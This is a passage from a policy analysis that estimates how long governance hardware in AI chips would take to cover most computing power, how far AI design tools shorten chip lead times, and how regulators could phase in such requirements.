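The rest of the estimate depends on how fast the installed stock grows. This is the total computing power of all the AI chips in use. Suppose it multiplies by *G* each year, every new chip has the feature from some date on, and nobody retires any chips. If the stock on that date is 1, it is *G*<sup>t</sup> after *t* years, and the old chips still account for 1. The share of computing power without the feature is therefore

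share without the feature = 1 ÷ *G*<sup>t</sup> = *G*<sup>−t</sup>

This share falls to *s* after *t* = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln *G* years. If the stock doubles every year, the share falls to 10% after ln 10 ÷ ln 2 = 3.3 years.

| Yearly growth (*G*) | Old chips fall to 50% | To 10% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.3 | 0.8 years | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
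| 2.5 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, because it is the sum of all past sales. The latest year's chips would then make up 60% of the stock, and the latest two years' chips 84%. This agrees with Epoch AI's remark that two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

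The stock has recently grown a little faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, partly because sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. For the next year or two, 2.5 is a sensible value for *G*.

The formula can be tested on two past changes of chip generation. Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of Nvidia's total computing power for every quarter up to the end of 2024, and found that the total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The table compares the formula's results with the combined share held by all chips older than Ampere (the A100's generation) after Ampere appeared in the data, and by all chips older than Hopper (the H100's) after Hopper did.

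| Time since the new generation appeared | Formula with *G* = 2.3 | Chips older than Ampere | Chips older than Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 51% | 51% |
| 1.75 years | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| 3 years | 8% | 9% | Not in the data |

The formula runs about two months ahead in the first year, presumably because Nvidia keeps selling the old generation while it ramps up production of the new one. After that, the formula is close. The test is imperfect because Epoch AI knew the location of only about a fifth of the chips and estimated the rest from Nvidia's revenue.

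At the same growth rate of 2.3x per year, old chips fall to about 10% of the stock after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Those seem to be roughly the shares at which Petrie and Aarne stop counting old chips as useful at the frontier, although they don't define the end point that way. At the newer growth rate of 2.5x per year, old chips would fall to those shares after about 2.5 and 3.5 years.

Revising both ranges changes the total from 3.7 to 7.9 years to about 4.3 to 7.5 years. The published estimate is still largely sound, except for its shortest case. If a flexHEG first ships in September 2030, old chips would fall to 10% in early 2033.

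### Retirement, gaps and slower growth

That date depends on the formula's three assumptions. One of them, that nobody retires a chip, makes the wait look too long. If owners retire a fraction *d* of the old computing power each year while the total still grows by a factor of *G*, the old chips' share after *t* years becomes ((1 − *d*) ÷ *G*)<sup>t</sup>. At today's growth rate, retiring 10% a year shortens the wait for the 10% mark from 2.5 years to 2.3. If the total grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead, it would shorten the wait by more than a year.

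The lifespan of AI chips is uncertain. Epoch AI found estimates ranging from 3 to more than 9 years and used 5 years. The low estimate comes from a cluster of 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs, and the high one comes from 268 GPU failures in 54 days on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1. Both include faults that technicians could sometimes repair, so real lifetimes may be longer. Owners may also keep old chips longer if new ones come with restrictions.

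The assumption that every new chip has the feature makes the wait look too short. If a fraction *f* of newly installed computing power lacks it, then

share without the feature = *G*<sup>−t</sup> + *f* × (1 − *G*<sup>−t</sup>)

At today's growth and with 5% of new computing power exempt, old and exempt chips together would take 3.2 years to fall to 10% of total computing power. With 10% exempt, their share would never fall that low. A rule that only Nvidia followed would leave a far larger gap, because Nvidia's share of total computing power is only a little over 60%, according to Epoch AI. Chips made by Chinese companies are another likely gap, because those companies needn't follow an American rule. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

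Steady growth is the weakest assumption. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the present pace can continue past 2030, when chips with a built-in flexHEG would first ship, because AI chips would start to use a significant part of the world's electricity. If growth then slowed to a factor of 2 a year, old chips would fall to 10% of the total at the start of 2034. At a factor of 1.5, they would reach that level in the middle of 2036. If yearly sales stopped growing, the formula would no longer apply. Each year's sales would add only 60% of the original stock, so old chips would take 15 years to fall to 10%, though in practice most of them would have worn out before then.

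Retrofitting could shorten the wait, because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If those five retrofitted all their chips on the day the new chips came out, 29% of computing power would lack the feature. At today's growth rate, that share would fall to 10% in 14 months, compared with 30 months without retrofitting.

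### Why other estimates differ

Other published estimates range from under 2 years to 12, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Designing and testing one flexHEG version for retrofitting, without installing it | Under 2 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Getting a retrofit or new firmware into use, if integration is easy | 2–4 |
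| CNAS | Making chips secure enough, with leading firms doing the work | 1.5–4 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Building flexHEGs into new chips until older ones stop mattering at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 |
| Ansari | Research and development, then 4 years of deployment | 5.5–8 |
| Forecasting AI Futures | Replacing the chips in major data centers with tamper-proof ones | 6–12 |

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that building governance hardware into chips would take 18 months to 4 years, mainly to protect governance functions from tampering. It recommends working in stages, starting with firmware for exported chips, followed by tamper-evident hardware and then tamper-proof chips in later generations.

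Ansari's figures, published two years later, come from the same CNAS report, so they are not independent confirmation. The four years of deployment fit the formula if growth is slow or the target is strict. At today's growth rate, the share of old chips would fall to 2.6% after four years.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from early 2026, also draws on CNAS, but uses the 4 to 8 years that CNAS's table of threats and defenses gives for fully tamper-proof hardware. It subtracts a year for progress since 2024, then adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centers. The total is much longer than Petrie and Aarne's, mainly because the post assumes the security research must finish before replacement begins. A manufacturer could do some of that research while designing the chip, but it can't start making the chips until it has a working design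 for the parts inside them.

The estimates have less evidence behind them than their number suggests. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and *Part II*, and the other estimates draw on one or both. All the ranges are expert judgments, and no company has yet built such hardware into an AI chip and shown how long it took.

They also assume that someone has already decided what to build. Forecasting AI Futures adds about a year for writing the policy first. Several governments could take much longer to agree.

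### What the last 10% could do

Whether 10% is low enough depends on what a government wants to prevent. The most advanced models need the largest clusters of chips, and companies will mostly build those clusters from new chips. A scattered remainder of old chips therefore matters little if the aim is to monitor the leading developers.

A fixed limit on the size of training runs is different, because old chips keep their computing power even as their share of the total shrinks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, with each unit equal to the computing power of one H100. One percent of that is more than 150,000 units. The largest data center in the world in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000, according to Epoch AI.

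By 2030 the remainder would be far larger. Even if the stock only doubled each year from early 2026, the chips sold before September 2030 would have about 26 times the computing power of that 15 million. They could be just 10% of the total in early 2034 and still train any model that exists today. More efficient training methods would also let the same chips do more.

Anyone who wanted to break the limit would have to combine enough old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the chips may not need to be in one building, because developers are learning to spread training across many data centers. It gives a cluster of 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in such training. Thirty such clusters of H100s would hold the 150,000 units above. Moving data between them would be slow, but a government that had decided to cheat might accept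 that.

The global share of old chips is the wrong measure for a treaty between rivals, because one country could hold most of them. Even a small number of old chips could be valuable to smugglers, since buyers who wanted to avoid the rules would pay more for chips without the governance hardware. Governments would therefore need some other check on old chips, such as a register and inspections, long after new chips were doing most of the computing.

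### Prototypes and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They chose that date because companies planned to build very large data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI systems developed after 2030 might still run on the hardware in those data centers.

Progress since then has been slow. Developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and the projects received about $4 million from two funders the same month, according to Forecasting AI Futures. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. This gives a useful clue to what the chip is doing, but the prototype is far from a processor that can check or stop the work. Forecasting AI Futures reported that no flexHEG projects were active by early 2026. Two start-ups were developing related parts, with Tamper Sec working on physical protection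 for existing servers and Earendil on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

Funding is one reason this hardware would take years to develop. Petrie and Aarne outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate projects for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automatic rule checks. Their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. A team of 25 would need two to almost four years even if nobody had to wait for a colleague's work, and several of the projects depend on one another. Private investors are unlikely to fund all of this unless a government promises to require or buy the hardware, because customers have little reason to pay for hardware that restricts them.

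Nothing built into chips can meet the 2027 goal, because Nvidia's 2027 designs are almost certainly closed to changes. A full retrofit is nearly as unlikely to meet it. A retrofit would take two to four years, so one started in early 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031, and nobody has announced a program of that size. The enclosure alone might be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne thought data centers could have a basic tamper-evident version in one to three years.

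By the end of 2027, governments could realistically have firmware that reports a usage count, software records of training runs, and seals and cameras in some data centers. These could check a company that mostly cooperates, but they would not stop a government determined to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that research on such mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive" because of the long lead times. At the present growth rate, each year of delay in building them into chips multiplies the computing power in chips without them by 2.5.

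## Which stages of chip design AI tools can shorten

AI now writes much of the software industry's code and some of the code for new circuits, so past lead times may overstate how long future chips will take. For a request made in December 2026, three years is still a good estimate for new circuitry, because the chips that might include it are already in development and AI tools do little to speed up manufacturing. For a chip that a company starts designing in 2028, two years is a fair guess. Even if AI made design instantaneous, manufacturing and testing would still take about a year.

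### Savings that companies have measured

The largest published time saving is in designing standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers combine into a chip. Each new manufacturing process needs its own versions of about 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says that redrawing them used to take eight people about 10 months and that an AI program now does it overnight on one GPU (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*).

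This doesn't mean that Nvidia's chips now arrive 10 months sooner, because one team can redraw the cells while others plan the chip and write its code. Rubin's schedule probably already includes the saving, since Nvidia has had the program, NVCell, for some time. An earlier Nvidia post, *Silicon Express Lanes*, describes it as cutting months of work for ten people to a couple of days, and PC Gamer reports that Dally told this year's audience it was on its second or third version.

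Nvidia also speeds up design by running its circuit simulations and formal proofs on a faster processor, its own Vera CPU. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Vera was 1.5 times as fast as a rival AMD chip in early tests. At that rate, a simulation that takes 12 hours on the AMD chip would take 8 hours on Vera. Nvidia is using Vera to design Rosa, its CPU for 2028.

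For small chips, AI agents can already do the whole design. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent from the company Verkor that turned a 219-word brief into the finished layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote and tested each block. It ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with Spike, an existing simulator that shows what a correct processor would do. When the results differed, the agent searched the logs for the cause. In one case, it found that the processor was still carrying out instructions that a jump should have skipped. Finally, it revised the code to make the circuit faster and produced the layout.

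The resulting design is about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011 and measures 70 by 70 micrometers. An H100's die has about 166,000 times that area. *ChipOmni* (2026) presents a larger design, a processor with memory, several peripherals and 224,181 standard cells in total. Its agent also worked without human help, and the layout passed the standard checks that it follows the manufacturing rules and matches the intended circuit.

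| Task | Before | With AI | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing standard cells for a new process | 8 people, 10 months | One night on one GPU | Nvidia |
| Small processor, from brief to layout | No comparison | 12 hours | Verkor |
| Shrinking arithmetic units in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | Engineers' own versions | 8–10% smaller, weeks saved | OpenAI |
| Getting three extra AI models to run fast on Jalapeño | No comparison | Under 2 months | OpenAI |

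Every figure in the table comes from the company that built or used the tool, and only Nvidia gives a duration for the same task without AI. AI agents still seem to do poorly on harder design work. On a benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026, the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents made the test difficult on purpose, so the score is more useful for tracking progress than for estimating how much of an engineer's work AI can do.

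### Verification is still the slow part

Dally calls verification the "long pole" in chip design. AI tools are common there but mostly handle separate tasks. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 industry survey used AI beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the process. Participants most often used AI to find the causes of bugs, write tests and analyze which situations the tests had missed. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining its results. The survey also counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so it doesn't show how many teams use modern agents.

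Researchers have tried using agents for the last, slowest part of testing. Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, had agents look for gaps in formal proofs and write the missing properties. Coverage, the share of planned situations that the checks reach, rose on both open-source and internal designs. Higher coverage may mean fewer missed bugs, but it doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish. *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026) sorts the gaps that agents fail to close into six categories for engineers to review.

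Verkor's agent had an easier task than Nvidia's engineers would have designing a usage counter, because Spike already defined the correct result for every instruction. For a new counter, somebody must first decide what should happen if the power fails halfway through an update. If an AI agent misinterprets that requirement and then writes both the circuit and its tests, a faulty circuit may pass.

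Survey results on finished chips don't yet show AI reducing respins. Siemens reported that the share of projects with production-ready first silicon fell again between 2024 and 2026, so respins became more common while teams were adopting AI. Results might have been worse without AI, since chips have become more complex, but the trend is a reason to doubt that AI will remove respins from the schedule.

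### OpenAI's Jalapeño, from first hires to deployment

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a good test of how much AI helps in practice, because OpenAI credits AI for the chip's short schedule and has made many of the dates public. The chip is designed for inference (running finished AI models) rather than training new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom helped with connectivity and other areas.

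In June 2026, OpenAI advertised that it had developed its Jalapeño chip "from design to production in nine months". ServeTheHome's report on OpenAI's conference talk, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), explains that the nine months run only from the first circuit code to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out.

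| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First circuit code (nine months before tape-out) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Between early 2026 and May 2026 | First chips in the lab |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned production |

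The date of the first chips is uncertain. ServeTheHome's timeline shows OpenAI's coding model running in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had worked with real silicon for only three months.

If OpenAI meets its deployment date, the whole project will have taken about 30 months. That is at the short end of the 30 to 40 months estimated for Rubin, even though Jalapeño has a simpler purpose and OpenAI had no older software to support. For a regulator estimating when a new function could reach data centers, 30 months is a better comparison than nine.

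AI probably accounts for a small part of the speed with which OpenAI designed its chip. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, engineers gave already optimized parts to the AI, which searched for better settings and took weeks off the schedule. Shan and colleagues report that this made one type of arithmetic unit 8% smaller and another 10%. They also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a strong team for the speed.

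Brockman may have been describing only one of several uses of AI. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI also helped to explore designs and shorten rounds of measurement and verification. All About Circuits quotes Brockman as telling CNBC that the effect on the timeline "was very surprising to us". A total saving of one to three months would fit both accounts. Nobody can measure the saving properly without a similar project that did not use AI.

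After tape-out, Jalapeño has progressed more slowly than Rubin. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of Rubin's complete package to October 2025, one month before Jalapeño's, though Rubin's main die had gone to the factory that summer. Nvidia was shipping Rubin in volume within a year. OpenAI still had only engineering samples in August 2026, and production was due to rise gradually during 2027. The revised version, which should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, may explain some of the difference. OpenAI also has less experience than Nvidia and probably a weaker claim on scarce factory capacity.

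### What a tenfold faster design would save

AI might speed up circuit code, verification, layout and firmware, because people and programs do all of this work on computers. Making wafers, packaging them with memory and testing the finished chips are physical steps. Better software can help to plan them, but a wafer still has to pass through hundreds of machines. Reliability trials also take a fixed time. A standard life test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and testing more chips at once doesn't shorten it.

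Suppose a chip needs 24 months of design and 12 months of manufacture and testing, one after the other. If AI makes design *k* times as fast, then

total time = 24 ÷ *k* + 12 months

With *k* = 10, the total falls from 36 months to 14.4, made up of 2.4 months for design and 12 for the factory. It would fall to 3.6 months only if the factory also became ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Krishna and colleagues mention the law as a reason to automate the entire design, but their agent stops at the finished layout, before manufacturing begins.

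The next table adds a case in which verification takes half the design time and becomes only 1.5 times as fast, while the rest of the design work becomes ten times as fast.

| Effect of AI | Design | Manufacture and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| All design twice as fast | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Verification 1.5 times as fast, the rest ten times | 9.2 months | 12 months | 21.2 months |
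| All design ten times as fast | 2.4 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
| Design takes no time | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The two-year guess for a design that starts in 2028 is based on the second row. Reaching two years would require much larger time savings than OpenAI has shown so far, but AI tools are improving quickly and companies have barely begun to connect them across the whole process.

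### Reasons to expect larger or smaller gains

AI could also shorten the 12 months after tape-out by improving verification. Preventing one respin would save about three months, the length of Blackwell's delay. That is 8% of a 39-month project and 17% of a 17.4-month one, so avoiding respins becomes more valuable as design gets faster.

Testing includes a lot of software work, which AI can speed up. Using its own models, OpenAI got three AI models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. Testing Rubin and getting its chips and racks to work together took perhaps four to six months, in addition to the factory steps. Halving that time would save two or three months.

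A small security processor added beside the AI chip would avoid some of the physical limits, because it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory and so wouldn't compete with AI chips for them. AI agents can already lay out circuits of a suitable size. The design in *ChipOmni* probably has well over ten times as many transistors as one of the blocks in Petrie's off-switch proposal. However, the layout checks that design passed don't test whether an attacker could defeat the chip. An added chip is also less secure than a built-in circuit.

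Manufacturing capacity may limit the gains for AI chips. Jalapeño needs advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and leading-edge wafers, all of which were scarce by early 2026, and its main die uses the same generation of TSMC process as Rubin's. If AI makes design cheap enough for many more companies to try it, more companies will compete for the same factories.

Faster design can also leave too little time to reserve capacity. Suppose a company has to book packaging and memory 18 months before shipment. During a 36-month project, it can do this while engineers are still designing the chip. But a project that could take 14.4 months would take 18, unless the company booked capacity before design began.

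Companies may also use the time they save to design larger chips. Nvidia's Tim Costa, quoted by Burt, says that the traditional design process can't keep up with the growing complexity of chips, and that single packages are approaching a trillion transistors. Nvidia might use AI to fit more into each yearly release, which its customers would probably prefer to an earlier launch. Each chip would then be better, but the lead time would hardly change.

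### What faster design means for regulators

Faster design would help a regulator less than it helps the manufacturer, because a request also has to wait for a design that is still open to new functions. On average,

wait = time from closing to shipment + half the time between new designs

In the earlier example of a company that starts a design every 12 months and closes it 24 months before shipment, the average wait was 24 + 6 = 30 months. If design becomes ten times as fast, the 12 months of design work after closing shrink to 1.2, and the wait falls to 1.2 + 12 + 6 = 19.2 months. That cuts development time by 60%, but the regulator's average wait by only 36%. Starting a design every six months would reduce the wait further, to 16.2 months.

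In the next few years, AI may help more by letting designers make changes later than by bringing chips out sooner. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI said that it kept making major changes to Jalapeño up to the day it froze the code. If Nvidia can work that way, the chance of getting a simple usage counter into Feynman might rise from one in five to about one in four. But Nvidia would need more time to verify a security function that has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner than to verify a change that makes arithmetic faster.

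Firmware should benefit from AI tools sooner because it doesn't have to be manufactured. The tools might shorten the estimated time for a counter in firmware from 6 to 12 months to 4 to 8 months.

Chips may also change faster than the rules written for them. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department 270 days to propose a rule. OpenAI took about that long to go from its first circuit code to tape-out. A company could therefore finish designing a chip before seeing a draft of the requirements, and then need another chip generation to comply.

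New products don't always need new circuits. In November 2026, Google announced two more versions of its TPU, its own AI chip, bringing the year's total to four new systems (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). One puts two chips in a single package, and the other works with a different CPU (Tom's Hardware, *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*). A rule that listed chips by name would need frequent updates to cover such variants. BIS's 2023 limits would work better for them, because putting two identical chips in one package doubles the total processing performance and leaves the performance density unchanged.

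Even a company that could design a chip in weeks to get around a new limit would need most of a year to make and test it in volume. A regulator could use that time to respond, but only if it knew about the chip, and companies don't have to tell anyone when they tape one out.

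## Setting deadlines that fit hardware design

A rule that requires new circuits has to leave time for design, manufacture and testing, and AI tools shorten only part of that time. If a government published a finished rule in July 2027, it could reasonably require software checks on existing chips by about January 2028, new firmware by about October 2028, and new circuits from about the end of 2030. Governments that have required product redesigns in other industries have usually allowed about four years.

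### Laws that forced a redesign

Under the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a revised emission standard can't apply to makers of heavy-truck engines before the model year that begins four years after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues it, and it must then stay in force for at least three model years. EPA published its latest limit on nitrogen oxides in January 2023, and the limit starts with model year 2027.

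Even with that much notice, manufacturers don't know exactly what they will have to do. In July 2026, EPA proposed changing the rule but keeping its numerical limit, according to *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026). *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the changes would ease requirements that manufacturers blame for higher costs. The changes would also let manufacturers pay a penalty to sell engines that exceed the limit. In mid-November, truck owners were still waiting for the final version (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*). *The Great EPA27 Engine Pivot* (FleetOwner, 2026) describes manufacturers and truck owners changing their plans at the last minute.

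Diesel trucks need a fluid that cleans their exhaust. To enforce the emissions limit, engines now lose power if the driver lets the fluid run out. Environmental groups object most strongly to EPA's proposal to end that loss of power. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), which seven other groups signed, warns that a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much pollution. A later government could weaken a chip rule in the same way, by keeping a limit on computing but removing the firmware that enforces it.

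The Clean Air Act also required new cars to capture fuel vapor during refueling. The requirement covered 40% of each manufacturer's sales in the fourth model year after EPA issued the standard, 80% in the fifth and all sales after that. Congress wanted the standard by November 1991, but EPA issued it in 1994, after losing in court. Manufacturers still got their full notice because the phase-in was timed from when EPA issued the standard, not from when the law passed.

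The US requirement for rear-view cameras in new vehicles took ten years to come fully into force. Congress passed the law in February 2008 and wanted a standard within three years, but the Department of Transportation took six. Manufacturers then had until May 2016 to equip 10% of their new vehicles, until May 2017 for 40%, and until May 2018 for all of them.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) phased in a requirement for digital tuners in televisions, starting with the largest screens. Half of the largest sets needed one from July 2004 and all of them from July 2005, with smaller sets following. In 2005, the FCC made the final deadlines for medium and small sets four months earlier.

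The EU's common-charger law of November 2022 required USB-C ports on phones and other small devices from December 28, 2024, and on laptops from April 28, 2026. Apple switched its new phones to USB-C in September 2023, 15 months early. Two years was enough because USB-C had existed since 2014 and many devices already used it.

| Requirement | Law | Final rule | Full effect | Did the deadline hold? |
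|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner truck engines | 1990 (current text) | January 2023 | Model year 2027 | The limit has, but other terms were still changing in November 2026 |
| Fuel-vapor capture | November 1990 | 1994 | Model year 2000 | The rule was over two years late and the phase-in moved with it |
| Rear-view cameras | February 2008 | March 2014 | May 2018 | The rule was three years late, but manufacturers' final date held |
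| Digital tuners | 1962 (general power) | August 2002 | March 2007 | The FCC moved the last dates forward |
| Common charger | November 2022 | Not needed | April 2026 | Yes for phones |

These changes took about three and a half to five and a half years from final rule to full effect, so three to four years for new circuits in AI chips would not be unusually generous. The government's delays in writing the camera and fuel vapor rules added years before the manufacturers' time began.

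### What a chip rule could borrow

The notice period should start when the regulator publishes a complete technical specification. The Chip Security Act instead starts the period at enactment, so every month Commerce spends writing the rule leaves manufacturers one less month to comply.

Stable requirements matter for chips because a design finalized in 2028 might stay on sale until 2032. BIS replaced its first test for AI chips after only a year. If it changed a circuit requirement that quickly, a chip could be out of date before it shipped. The regulator could promise not to change the circuit requirements for three years while still allowing firmware changes, which it will need to fix security flaws.

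The television rule shows the risk of requiring a function in only half of a product class. Retailers ordered the cheaper sets without tuners, and manufacturers complained that they couldn't sell enough sets with them. Buyers who dislike monitoring would likewise choose chips without a usage counter. It would be better to require the counter in one whole class at a time, starting with the most powerful data-center chips. The regulator should also measure coverage by computing power, because a company could otherwise meet a quota by adding the counter to its least powerful chips.

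The next table shows how much would be lost with a gradual start. It assumes that the installed stock grows 2.5-fold a year and that nobody retires chips. The middle row applies the fuel-vapor percentages to each year's new computing power.

| Requirement | Share without the function after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Time until it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
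| All new chips at once | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% | 2.5 years |
| 40%, then 80%, then 100% | 76% | 42% | 17% | 7% | 3.6 years |
| Nothing for two years, then all | 100% | 100% | 40% | 16% | 4.5 years |

A phase-in is 13 months slower than a full requirement that every company could meet at once, but 11 months faster than waiting two years for the slowest products. It therefore makes sense if some chips are ready much earlier than others.

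Manufacturers could also stockpile chips before the deadline. The U.S. Code lets EPA redefine a model year if companies build vehicles early to avoid a new standard, and chips are much easier to store than trucks. Even without stockpiling, a deadline based on when the factory makes the wafers would let old chips ship for about 16 weeks longer than one based on shipment. At present growth, the computing power of chips without the function would rise by about a third in those weeks. A deadline based on shipment is therefore better, though a company with unsold stock would lose money, as Nvidia did with the H20.

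Regulators can use credits to reward companies that comply early. EPA's 2023 rule lets engine makers earn credits by selling cleaner engines before 2027 and use them later. Similarly, a chip company that shipped the counter a year early could earn the right to sell an older design for a little longer. The credits would have to expire, because otherwise a company could save enough of them to keep selling unmonitored chips for years.

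Finally, most of these laws specify a result. A fuel-vapor system must capture 95% of the vapor, and a car's display must show a certain area behind the bumper. The charger law names a particular connector, which makes compliance easier to check but a better connector harder to adopt. A chip rule could require that an owner be unable to hide more than, say, 5% of a chip's use, and let each company decide how to ensure that.

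Such a result is hard to test, though. A laboratory can measure vapor, but not how well a chip will resist an attack nobody has thought of yet. Companies may also design for the test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognized the official emissions test and cleaned its diesel cars' exhaust properly only then. A regulator should therefore buy chips on the open market and pay independent experts to attack them.

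### A sample timetable

Suppose the government publishes a complete specification in July 2027. The rule first requires checks on chips already in data centers, then firmware or added boards, and finally a protected counter in new chips.

| Stage | Notice | Range of dates | Best single date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks: owners register chips and return signed reports | 3–9 months | October 2027 to April 2028 | January 2028 |
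| Firmware: a usage counter on existing and new chips | 9–18 months | April 2028 to January 2029 | October 2028 |
| Added boards: network cards that monitor existing servers | 2–4 years | July 2029 to July 2031 | July 2030 |
| New circuits: a protected counter in newly designed chips | 26–50 months | September 2029 to September 2031 | End of 2030 |

The software stage can be short because Nvidia's data-center chips already have identity keys and Nvidia already sells monitoring software. This stage would take longer for companies whose chips lack these keys, and those companies might have to rely on inspections.

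The firmware dates allow 6 to 12 months for development and another 3 to 6 for server makers to test the update and owners to install it. AI tools could save a few months. This stage would take longer if the chips had too little protected memory, and it could fail if Nvidia refused to sign the firmware. Boards need new hardware but not a new AI chip. Their date depends mostly on whether Nvidia gives other companies' cards access to its GPUs' memory.

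New circuits have to wait for the next chip whose design is still open, so a small delay can push their date back by a year. On the central guess, the design of Nvidia's possible 2029 chip closes in August 2027, a month after the sample rule comes out. A simple counter that engineers had already tested might make it into that chip. Otherwise it would go into the 2030 chip, whose design closes in August 2028. In that case, the specification could slip by a year without changing Nvidia's date, but a slip of 14 months would push the counter to 2031. The range extends to September 2031 because other manufacturers may have less convenient schedules or need a respin. If AI makes design twice as fast, almost every manufacturer could comfortably meet a deadline at the end of 2030.

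The rule also needs a later deadline for old designs that are still in production. After Intel began selling processors with repaired circuits, it kept launching others without them. A deadline of January 2033 would give manufacturers two years to replace their remaining designs.

### Measures that need no new hardware

A government can restrict who uses AI chips without waiting for any of these stages. BIS announced its rule on renting them remotely on November 15, 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang.

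According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000 (about 760 H100s) in one data center or several that work together as one.

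Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, two months after the rule took effect. BIS could act this fast because the rule doesn't require anyone to change a chip. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the defense bill released in December would go further and order Commerce to require licences for remote access. That would make the policy harder for a later administration to drop.

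The rule depends on what companies know about their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a front company, or rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Ansari describes the same weakness in identity checks for cloud customers, who can divide their work among providers, but still rates such checks as feasible in the near term. Ansari also notes that, to bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses and for how long. A regulator could ask for those records now. The records don't cover companies that run their own data centers, so the regulator would need electricity readings and inspections for those.

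### Export permission as a reward

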